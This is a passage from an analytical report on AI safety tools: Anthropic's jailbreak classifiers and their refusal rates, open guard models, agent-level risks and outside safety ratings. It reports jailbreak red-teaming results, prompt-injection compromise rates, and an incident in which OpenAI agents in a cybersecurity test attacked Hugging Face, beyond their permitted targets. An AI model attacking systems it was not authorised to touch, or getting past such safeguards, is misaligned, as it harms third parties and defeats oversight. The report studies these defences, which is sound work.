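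The second system needed less computing than the first and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary conversations than the model did alone, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The system also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the often-quoted 0.38 applies only to the system limited to chemical weapons.

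There is good evidence that the classifiers add a lot of protection beyond a model's trained refusals. On a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%, but adding both of the prototype's classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A linear probe, the simple method that DeepMind's researchers had suggested for monitoring advanced models, checks all traffic using Claude's own internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the user's message and Claude's answer together. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

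$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| | Original, 2025 paper | Original design, retested for the 2026 paper | Successor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious breaches that testers found | – | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
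| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.38 points more | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Added computing | 23.7% | – | About 1% |

(A serious breach is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.)

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* presents the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop. The retest gives a fairer comparison because the original design refused 0.073% of traffic by then, so the new design accounts for a drop of about a third. The saving in computing is much more impressive, as the new design adds only 3.5% as much computing as the retested original did. At a million messages a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals, some of which may be correct.

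The evidence that the successor blocks more attacks is promising but limited. At the original design's rate, testers would have found about four serious breaches in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which could be partly luck. The rounds of testing also offered different rewards and targeted different Claude models.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the successor, but it may still fail against some determined experts. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak for the original, while Anthropic later wrote that its reward programme had turned up one. The two statements may refer to different rounds of testing.

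Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, and they measure performance against deliberate attacks by people and software. Llama Guard 4's 69% comes from a mixed set of ordinary violations, so it can't be compared directly with them. The difference in effort is still clear, because Anthropic has published attack results, refusals on real traffic and running costs for this one danger, whereas Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 4 includes it only as part of an average.

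Other companies could copy much of the method. They couldn't use the probe itself, because it depends on Claude's internal activity, but they could train one for an open model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a separate guard the size of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Producing good training data would be harder, because it requires a capable model that doesn't refuse requests and people who know the subject.

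### The guard that nobody installs

Even a perfect guard protects only the services that run it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the guard out, and someone planning an attack has a strong reason to do so. In its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the guard's conclusions.

The effect on misuse as a whole depends on two quantities:

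$$\text{share of attempts stopped} = \text{share through guarded services} \times \text{recall}$$

Nobody knows what share of misuse attempts goes through guarded services. If it were 30%, a guard with 90% recall would stop 27% of all attempts, and one with 99% recall would stop 29.7%.

| Attempts through guarded services | Stopped at 69% recall | Stopped at 90% recall | Stopped at 99% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
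| 30% | 20.7% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 60% | 41.4% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| 90% | 62.1% | 81.0% | 89.1% |

In the first row, the guard covers 30% of attempts. Years of work might raise its recall from 90% to 99%, which would stop 2.7 more attempts in every hundred. Persuading more services to install the guard with 90% recall, so that it covered 40% of attempts, would stop nine more in every hundred.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that blocked users give up. If half of them switched to an unguarded copy of an open model and got what they wanted there, the 90% guard would stop only 13.5% of attempts. A guard on a very capable model can still prevent serious harm if the unguarded alternatives give vague or wrong answers, but it prevents much less once an equally capable unguarded model is free to download.

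Most people probably use AI through hosted services and wouldn't know how to run a large model themselves. But people who want to build a weapon aren't typical users, and the effect on catastrophic risk depends on what they do. The popularity of hosted services is also a better argument for guards in general than for *open* guards, because the biggest services, including Claude and ChatGPT, run guards that their owners built and would have them even if no one had released one.

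Open guards matter more to small companies that host open models, since many of them would otherwise have no filter. Suppose 30 of every hundred attempts go through guarded services, with 25 going to large companies that have their own guards and five to small hosts that use an open guard. At 90% recall, the open guard would stop 4.5 of every hundred attempts. That would be a worthwhile gain for free software if a single successful attempt could kill many people. But the small hosts would have to choose a guard with a suitable rule and keep it switched on.

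The best evidence that an open guard could help with biological risk comes from OpenAI. It derived gpt-oss-safeguard from Safety Reasoner, which it uses to review biology content for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI relies on the same basic approach where the stakes are high. But a deployer who downloads the published model also has to supply a fast first filter and a detailed list of categories like those OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI's launch results include no separate score for biology.

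Together, the replies show that open guards can reduce catastrophic misuse somewhat, mainly by stopping people with little skill or persistence at services that would otherwise have no protection. They do little to stop a capable person who has a suitable open model and a private computer. In that case, the safeguards have to be in the model itself, like the extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open, or the developer has to withhold the weights.

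### When the danger is the agent itself

Catastrophic risk also includes people losing control of AI systems, where the main model itself might take actions that nobody authorised. A guard model labels text, and the text of a harmful action can look ordinary. A command to copy a file is the same whether the agent is making a backup or stealing data. A guard that receives only the command cannot distinguish the two, because the difference depends on what the user allowed.

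OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that involved writing commands to break into computers, so labelling their text as "hacking" would not have distinguished the permitted targets from Hugging Face.

Llama Guard's category for code interpreter abuse comes closest to addressing this problem. It covers attempts to overload a computer, gain rights that a program shouldn't have, and break out of the sealed-off area where a program runs. Meta left this category out of the averages it published for Llama Guard 4. For Llama Guard 3, the Llama 3 paper reports a recall of 88% on tool use, with a false positive rate of 17.6%. At that rate, an agent that took ten harmless steps would probably set off at least one false alarm, as with Granite Guardian's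 tool-call check.

Newer guards claim to cover much more of what agents do. SingGuard-NSFA divides its risks into seven areas, according to Help Net Security. Five concern requests to the agent:

- prompt injection and jailbreaks
- malicious code and cyberattacks
- theft of sensitive information
- dangerous operations and misuse of tools
- waste or abuse of computing resources

The other two, hazardous actions and leaks of sensitive information, concern the agent's output. In its faster mode, the guard takes about 50 milliseconds per check, quick enough to run before each action. Its developers report F1 scores above 94% on three test sets, including one they adapted from public collections of attacks on agents.

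Most of these areas involve a person attacking or misusing the agent. A guard trained on such cases might still stop an agent from deleting a database on its own initiative, because the command would look dangerous whatever the motive. It would be less likely to detect an agent pursuing an unauthorised goal through steps that each looked harmless. Meta's AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's behaviour with the user's request, is better suited to that problem, but Meta has tested it mainly on agents hijacked by outsiders.

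Sharma and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's method could also be adapted to threats from misaligned models by changing the constitution, but they did not test this. Adapting it this way would be harder than blocking help with weapons, because developers have far fewer clear examples of a model working against them than of dangerous chemistry questions.

Labels can still be useful as one layer among several. In Meta's Muse agent, classifiers screen requests and responses partly to control what Sheasha calls "frontier risk", but Meta designed the rest of the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent's sealed-off area and the Sentinel restrict it even when an action looks innocent, so they still offer some protection when a classifier gets the label wrong. But both are part of Meta's own service, and a deployer who downloads Llama Guard has to build the equivalent.

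## How outside ratings of AI companies count released safety tools

Several groups outside the industry rate AI companies on how safely or openly they work. In four of the best-known ratings, companies earn little or no credit for giving away guard models.

The most prominent outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, especially from AI. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June.

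### From evidence to grades

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 *indicators*, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding faults in its models, and sort them into six domains. Seven independent experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F nothing, with steps of about a third of a point for plus and minus. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores:

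$$\text{overall score} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5 + d_6}{6}$$

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total. Nothing within a domain has a fixed weight, so one expert could give generous credit for a released tool while another could ignore it. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

Two of the seven experts, David Krueger and Robert Trager, had already disagreed publicly about whether releasing gpt-oss-safeguard was a good idea, so its release might lead one expert to give a higher grade and another a lower one.

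| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** |

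Mistral came last with an F (0.33). The institute chose the nine companies mainly for having the most capable models. IBM, NVIDIA and Microsoft are not among them, so they get no credit in this rating for Granite Guardian, garak and PyRIT.

### Where released tools enter the index

Released tools count most directly in the existential safety domain, which covers extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. One of its four indicators, "Technical AI Safety Research", lists published work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. Most entries are papers, but the list also includes "weights, tools, code, transcripts, data", which companies nearly always publish alongside a paper. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations and model documentation.

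| Items listed | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **46** | **40** | **28** | **9** |

Meta's count for 2023 is zero, even though it published its papers on Llama Guard and CyberSecEval that December, so neither seems to have counted. Leaving out Llama Guard is defensible, since its first policy covered harms such as hate and ordinary crime but had no category for weapons of mass destruction. Leaving out CyberSecEval is harder to explain, because it tested whether models would help with cyberattacks. Some of Meta's five items for 2024 may be later editions of CyberSecEval.

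Petri, Bloom and Gemma Scope fit the definition much better, because the definition covers both interpretability and tests of alignment. But a count gives large and small projects equal weight, so if Gemma Scope 2 is on the list, it is only one of Google DeepMind's nine items for 2025, despite its enormous size.

Another indicator in the same domain, "Supporting External Safety Research", sounds like a natural place for free tools. Its definition asks about mentoring, funding and deep access to models, and doesn't mention tools. The Future of Life Institute records the following for the four companies:

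- *Anthropic* runs a four-month fellowship, supplies mentors to MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers), and usually gives $1,000 in credits to researchers whose projects it considers a priority.
- *OpenAI* has committed $7.5 million to a fund for alignment research that UK AISI created. It also supplies mentors to MATS and offers up to $1,000 in credits.
- *Google DeepMind* supplies mentors too, and has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Recipients may get access to its models.
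- *Meta* has no mentoring or grant programme that the institute could find, but it gave outside evaluators early access to versions of Muse Spark.

Anthropic's circuit-tracer gets in by a side door, since two participants in the fellowship wrote it. Meta's Purple Llama has no such route.

The institute also treats open models unevenly. It notes that the open weights of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral give researchers deep access in practice, but its entries for Meta and Google DeepMind don't mention the Llama and Gemma weights, which researchers can also download. The experts may have taken those weights into account anyway.

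According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the other six companies in this domain only because they had stronger records of publishing research and supporting outsiders. None of the three got more than a D+. One expert objected to interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", a criticism that would apply to Gemma Scope however widely researchers used it.

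The summary of the index's main findings singles out one guard, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, as a constructive attempt at existential safety. Anthropic has kept the classifiers closed, and they earned the mention by protecting its own service. The panel still judged the industry's efforts of this kind "entirely inadequate".

Guards can improve a company's grades in other domains in the same way. "Current harms" is based partly on how each company's flagship model scores on safety benchmarks, and "safety frameworks" includes the safeguards a company plans to put around its models. In both domains, the experts judge how the company handles its own models, so publishing the guard has no obvious further effect on the grade.

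### Meta's score with and without the credit

Meta got an F in existential safety. The index appears to round grades down, so the F means that Meta scored less than 0.7 there. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so everything Meta earned in this one, for tools or for anything else, added less than 0.7 / 6, or about 0.12, to its overall score. Without those points, Meta would still have at least 1.20, which is a D instead of a D+.

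The index has no weights for individual indicators, so the effect of more generous credit on the overall score can't be calculated. As an illustration, if the experts weighted the domain's four indicators equally, the research indicator would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score.

| Assumed credit for Meta's tools | Change | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| As published | – | 1.32 | D+ |
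| Research indicator rises from F to D | +0.04 | 1.36 | D+ |
| Research indicator rises from F to A | +0.17 | 1.49 | D+ |
| Whole domain rises from F to A | +0.67 | 1.99 | C- |

Even if the experts had given Meta an A for the whole research domain because of Llama Guard, Meta's overall letter grade would have stayed the same, and it would still have finished just behind Google DeepMind.

Meta's grades in the index also show no sign that releasing free guards did much to raise them. Meta failed in the first edition, in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. That year, Meta released Llama Guard 2 and 3 and two editions of CyberSecEval. It had a D by the winter 2025 edition and got a D+ in summer 2026, although by then it had apparently released no new guard for over a year. In the full index,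 the Future of Life Institute highlights Meta's progress in adopting a more detailed safety framework and offering rewards for finding faults that could contribute to a catastrophe. The indicators and the panel have changed somewhat between editions, so the grades aren't strictly comparable.

### AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Transparency Index

The list of research in the index began at AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) tracked what seven companies were doing to avert catastrophe. He compiled the list up to July 2025 as part of his assessment of how much each company boosted safety research, and the Future of Life Institute's staff have extended it since. A released tool could therefore earn a company credit at AI Lab Watch if it made the list. It would not raise the company's score in other categories, such as planning for dangerous capabilities, where Google DeepMind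 scored 26%, Anthropic 14%, and Meta and OpenAI zero.

Stein-Perlman weighted his criteria and categories by how important he thought they were. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. One reader asked him to drop the percentages, calling it silly to give a score based on guesswork. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so tools released since then, including Petri, can't affect its scores.

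SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates something narrower: the *safety frameworks* in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. It has four headings, which the Future of Life Institute borrowed for its own domain on frameworks:

- *Risk identification*: how a company looks for dangers.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation*: whether it sets measurable thresholds that trigger a response.
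- *Risk treatment*: how it contains models, puts safeguards around them and monitors them.
- *Risk governance*: who is responsible, who oversees them and what the company discloses.

A guard model could appear under risk treatment as one of the safeguards a company promises to run. None of the headings covers sharing the guard with others, so a company's rating would be the same whether it publishes its guard, as Meta did with Llama Guard, or keeps it private, as Anthropic does with its classifiers.

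Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much AI companies disclose rather than safety. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and IBM came first. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the researchers' finding that transparency had declined since 2024.

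The index assesses one flagship model per company. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), these were Granite 3.3 for IBM, Llama 4 for Meta and o3 for OpenAI. Granite Guardian is a separate model, so releasing it earned IBM no direct credit. IBM might earn one point out of a hundred for explaining which safeguards protect Granite 3.3, but it could do that without publishing the guard's weights. A customer who sees the ranking in IBM's marketing could easily take it as evidence that the guard works well, but the researchers didn't test how well it works.

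| Rating | What it assesses | Heading that could include a released guard | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of nine companies | Technical AI Safety Research, if the guard addresses extreme risks | Up to each expert, within a domain worth one sixth |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions of seven companies against catastrophic risk | Boosting safety research, on the same condition | Chosen by Stein-Perlman |
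| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | None for the release itself | None |
| Transparency Index | Disclosure about one flagship model per company | None for a separate guard | None |

### The case for more credit

A free guard or research tool is a *public good* because any number of people can use it without leaving less for others, and none of them has to build it again. University groups benefit from Gemma Scope, and small deployers benefit from open guards. A rating based only on how a company runs its own products does not count this benefit.

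The raters accept much of the argument for published research. The Future of Life Institute says its index includes such research because sharing it lets outsiders check the work, strengthens the field and shows a commitment beyond the company's own interests. All three reasons also apply to a well-documented guard model, arguably more than to a paper, since a deployer can start using the model the same day.

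Credit for released safety tools could also affect what companies do. The institute wants its grades to put reputational pressure on companies, and a company that responds to that pressure will put its effort into the work that earns marks. At present that work is governance and frameworks, so the index would not help someone at Meta argue for a Llama Guard 5.

Makers of open models have a related complaint. After coming last, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit, because a company that gives its models away can't monitor most of their users, and much of what it can do for safety is to release things. But Mistral weakened its case by not answering the survey that the institute sends to every company. Max Tegmark, the institute's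 president, said his staff had reached out "many, many times". Shieldstral couldn't have helped Mistral's rating, because it came out two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### The case against

The main objection is that releases are easy to count but reveal little about how a company behaves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have the most items on the research list. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that the same four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. If Anthropic's 46 research items had simply added points to its grade, the grade could have hidden that retreat.

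Meta's Llama Guard has had a category for the sexual exploitation of children since version 2, so Meta was helping other companies filter such material. But one of the index's experts called Meta itself "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding against it. Llama Guard may well have protected children on other companies' services, but its release doesn't show whether Meta's own products are safe for them.

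NVIDIA also maintains a safety tool, garak, and publishes guard models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that rates how models behave, regardless of what their makers publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan was also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks developed with NVIDIA. An open NVIDIA model did worst in the tracker on prompt injection, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, did best at 2.3%. NVIDIA's tools are therefore a poor guide to how well its own model resists attack, though this doesn't make them less useful to other people.

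Counting releases would also reward a company for publishing many small tools and then abandoning them. Llama Guard 4 would earn the same mark in 2026 as when it was new, although newer guards have overtaken it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes his tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, but a competition to publish the most repositories would have little value.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a version of this problem in its own index. It relies mainly on information that companies choose to make public, can't check most of their claims, and says that focusing on what it can observe and document may undervalue things like a company's safety culture. Giving companies more credit for releases would increase that focus.

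There are strong objections to counting tools toward a single grade for a company's safety, but they are much weaker if the tools are graded separately. A rater could publish one grade for how a company runs its own models and another for the tools it releases, with the second based on whether outsiders use them, whether the company still updates them and how they perform in independent tests. Meta would probably do better on the second grade than on the first, though Llama Guard's age would count against Meta. There would also be a reason to add IBM and NVIDIA to the AI Safety Index, which leaves them out. But checking each tool would take far more work than counting papers, and raters already struggle to keep up. AI Lab Watch, for example, was largely one person's project and closed when he stopped working on it.

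## How the releases compare: substitute for alignment research, separate work or marketing

Outside ratings give little weight to released tools, so they can't show whether a release was worth making. The table below compares the seven cases directly. For Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the "most serious risks" are those that safety frameworks cover, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

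| Release | Does the maker use it on its own products? | Is it maintained? | Have outsiders tested it? | Does it address the maker's most serious risks? | Does it raise demand for the maker's products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Not known | No new version since April 2025 | Yes, often | Partly, with a category for weapons of mass destruction | It probably did for Llama |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Not known | No new version since March 2025 | Yes, the text guard | Hardly, since its rules don't name such weapons | Slightly, for Gemma |
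| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Yes, according to IBM | Yes, latest version April 2026 | Yes | Unclear, but it covers wrong answers, which matter to IBM's customers | Yes, IBM also rents it out |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) and Shieldstral (Mistral) | OpenAI uses a more accurate internal version; not known for Mistral | OpenAI added policies in March 2026; Shieldstral dates from August 2026 | OpenAI's yes, Mistral's very little | Only if the deployer writes a rule | Possibly, by reassuring business customers |
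| CyberSecEval (Meta), PyRIT (Microsoft), garak (NVIDIA) | Yes for Meta and Microsoft | PyRIT and garak yes; CyberSecEval has had no new edition since 2025 | Yes | Partly, by testing for help with cyberattacks | PyRIT does, as part of a paid service |
| Petri and Bloom (Anthropic) | Yes, Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, Petri by Meridian Labs | Yes, Petri | Yes | Only through Anthropic's reputation |
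| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) and circuit-tracer (Anthropic) | Only on open models | Yes | Yes, with mixed results | Yes in aim, with little proof so far | Hardly |

Companies have maintained the tools they sell or rely on. IBM and Microsoft both charge for hosted versions of theirs, and Anthropic needs Petri for each new Claude model. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have no known role in their makers' products, and neither has had a new version in more than a year. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but a deployer choosing a tool could reasonably check whether its maker sells it or relies on it.

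### Whether the tools displace alignment research

Building a free tool could use staff, money or computing power that would otherwise go to alignment research. Releasing the tool could also let a company claim to be working on safety while doing little alignment research.

None of the companies appears to have published a budget or headcount for these tools. Their published figures suggest that training a guard takes little computing power. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on a single machine with about 10,000 examples. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, but it is itself a tool for alignment research. Running a guard can take much more computing power than training it, and OpenAI's safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. But OpenAI uses that power to protect its own products, and would do so even if it had never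 published a guard.

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson compares investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" next to spending on making systems more powerful. The estimate doesn't separate people who build guards from people who study alignment, so it can't show whether one group has grown at the other's expense.

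If safety teams are that small, even a modest project could matter. Suppose a company has 50 alignment researchers and moves five to work on a guard model for six months. It loses 2.5 person-years of research, or 5% of the year's total. The loss would be smaller if the company hired content moderation specialists instead, since writing policies and labelling messages takes different skills from studying a model's internal activity. Some of the work also helps both fields. For example, the linear probe in Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers is a standard method in interpretability research.

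Other parts of these companies compete for money on a much larger scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that in about a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job adverts show where a company wants to grow, not how many people it employs. But if alignment research at these companies is short of money, sales and product development are more likely causes than a free guard model.

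OpenAI's history fits this explanation. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard 14 months later, so the guard is unlikely to have caused those departures. It could still make the company look more committed to safety than its staffing suggests.

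There is some evidence that companies use these tools to support public claims about safety. When Meta launched CyberSecEval in 2023, it said the tests would help address risks outlined in the White House commitments, a set of voluntary promises from AI companies. That was fair, because the tests measure whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks, but it also let Meta count a free test suite towards a political promise. Meta still got an F for existential safety in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

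The displacement argument also assumes that the developer was already doing alignment research that a guard model could replace. The index's list of published safety research has nothing from Meta for 2023, when Meta released the first Llama Guard. Meta may have done work that it didn't publish or that the list left out, but Llama Guard more likely filled a gap in its safety work than caused one. Testing the argument properly would require a company to disclose how many people worked on alignment before, during and after a release.

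### Whether deployers need the tools

Another possibility is that guards and test suites do a different job from alignment research, one that deployers need and can't easily do themselves. The AI Alliance is an association of more than 140 companies, universities and other organisations. In its member survey for 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues received 110 responses, about half of them from businesses. Respondents rated safety at about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications, mainly for legal reasons, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction.

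Respondents most often asked for better safety tests, because they didn't trust the existing benchmarks. Automated red-teaming and better guardrails came next. Companies have since released Petri, PyRIT and garak, which help with testing, and newer guard models, which offer better guardrails.

The survey is better evidence that companies want open safety tools than that the tools protect against harm. Meta and IBM, which both make guard models, lead the group that ran it, and members of an alliance for open AI are more likely than most companies to want open tools. Two thirds of respondents hadn't come across a use of AI they considered too risky to deploy, so many were probably thinking of ordinary product faults rather than catastrophes.

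A few developers have described how they use the tools. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) is a guide for Java programmers, published less than a month after Mistral released Shieldstral, its guard. It shows how to run the guard locally, check messages in both directions and use tests to set the thresholds. Eisele had found that earlier guardrails quickly felt "incomplete or fragile", and wanted one that could follow a product's own policy. The guide shows that an outside developer could start using Shieldstral quickly, but not how many companies have done so.

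Download counts are a poor measure of how much a guard model is used. Llama Guard 4 was downloaded about 155,000 times in one month of 2026. A company that started 50 servers a day, each downloading a new copy, would account for 1,500 downloads a month, so about 100 such companies could produce the whole total. The total also includes downloads by researchers who only want to test the model. Download counts can also understate use, because a large platform might download the model once, copy it internally and run it on millions of messages.

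How much harm a guard prevents depends on how much harmful text reaches it, how much of that text it catches, and whether the deployer acts on the flags, so even an accurate count of users would not measure it. The number of messages screened would be a better measure of use, and makers of hosted services can count them. Jigsaw, for example, reported 500 million requests a day for Perspective in 2021. A company that downloads a guard usually has no reason to report its traffic.

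Better alignment could eventually reduce the need for guards. If the homework company's main model followed instructions perfectly, the company could tell it not to write whole essays and would need no guard to enforce the rule. Today's models are less reliable. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked separately. The company also needs a filter now, whatever later research achieves, and it has no researchers of its own to move between filter work and alignment research.

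### How the safety-washing study worked

A tool can also be useful mainly as publicity. The best-known study of misleading safety claims is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They use the word for presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. They tested whether well-known safety benchmarks measure anything beyond those abilities, in four steps:

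1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as maths, medical questions and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
2. They used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted mix of those benchmarks that best separates the models. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores.
3. They gave each model a capabilities score based on the mix.
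4. They calculated how closely the models' ranking by capabilities matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

For the last step they used *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety tests:

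| Model | Capabilities rank | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For test B, they add up to 24, so the correlation is −0.2. A company could expect to do better on test A just by building a more capable model, but not on test B.

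Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. As a yardstick for high ones, they note that the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Their results varied widely:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
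| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concludes that around half of the benchmarks largely track general ability or training compute. It cites Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test, BBQ, as a measure of safety. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

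A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is worthless. The most capable models often come from companies that also do the most safety training, which could raise both scores. Ren and colleagues partly deal with this by testing *base models*, which haven't yet been trained to chat, and TruthfulQA's correlation was still 69.7%. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is still an improvement, however the company achieved it. Ren and colleagues object to a company taking credit for safety work when it has only built a stronger model.

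### What the study means for guard models

Ren and colleagues tested chat models but no guards. They also left out transparency research, which would probably include Gemma Scope, because it lacked well-established benchmarks. Publishing a guard doesn't make the main model more capable, so it isn't safety-washing in their strict sense.

Some of their results even support using guards. More capable models had more knowledge that could help with weapons and were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so these problems were not going away as models improved. The data come from models from 2024 and earlier, and developers have since trained their models harder against jailbreaks, so the correlation for jailbreaks may well have changed.

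The method raises a doubt about claims that one guard improves on another. A new guard can beat an old one simply because its maker started from a better language model, as may have happened when ShieldGemma overtook Llama Guard. A fairer test compares a guard with its own base model, which is given the rules in a prompt but has no guard training. In such comparisons published by IBM, OpenAI and Google, guard training helped, though the gain ranged from large on IBM's custom rules to less than three points on OpenAI's public test sets. Ren and colleagues warn, however, that companies can easily ignore a custom of holding the model constant.

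The study also complicates the idea that guard models displace more valuable work. It found that popular "alignment" benchmarks mostly measured general ability, and it criticised alignment theory as a poor guide to choosing research. Those benchmarks measure whether people like a model's answers, a much narrower question than whether the model secretly pursues another goal. But a company that moved staff from this kind of alignment work to a guard model might sacrifice little safety.

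Ren and colleagues list public relations as one cause of safety-washing, especially when a company is under public or regulatory pressure, but they didn't measure how often safety-washing happens. More loosely, the term covers any work that a company presents as a contribution to safety when it adds little. An outdated guard model could fit that description if its developer still promoted it as adequate protection, even if the developer had built it in good faith.

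### The critique of corporate openness

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) accept that open AI can let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system. But they argue that large companies also promote openness to strengthen their own position, since few others have the computing power, data and labour to build large models.

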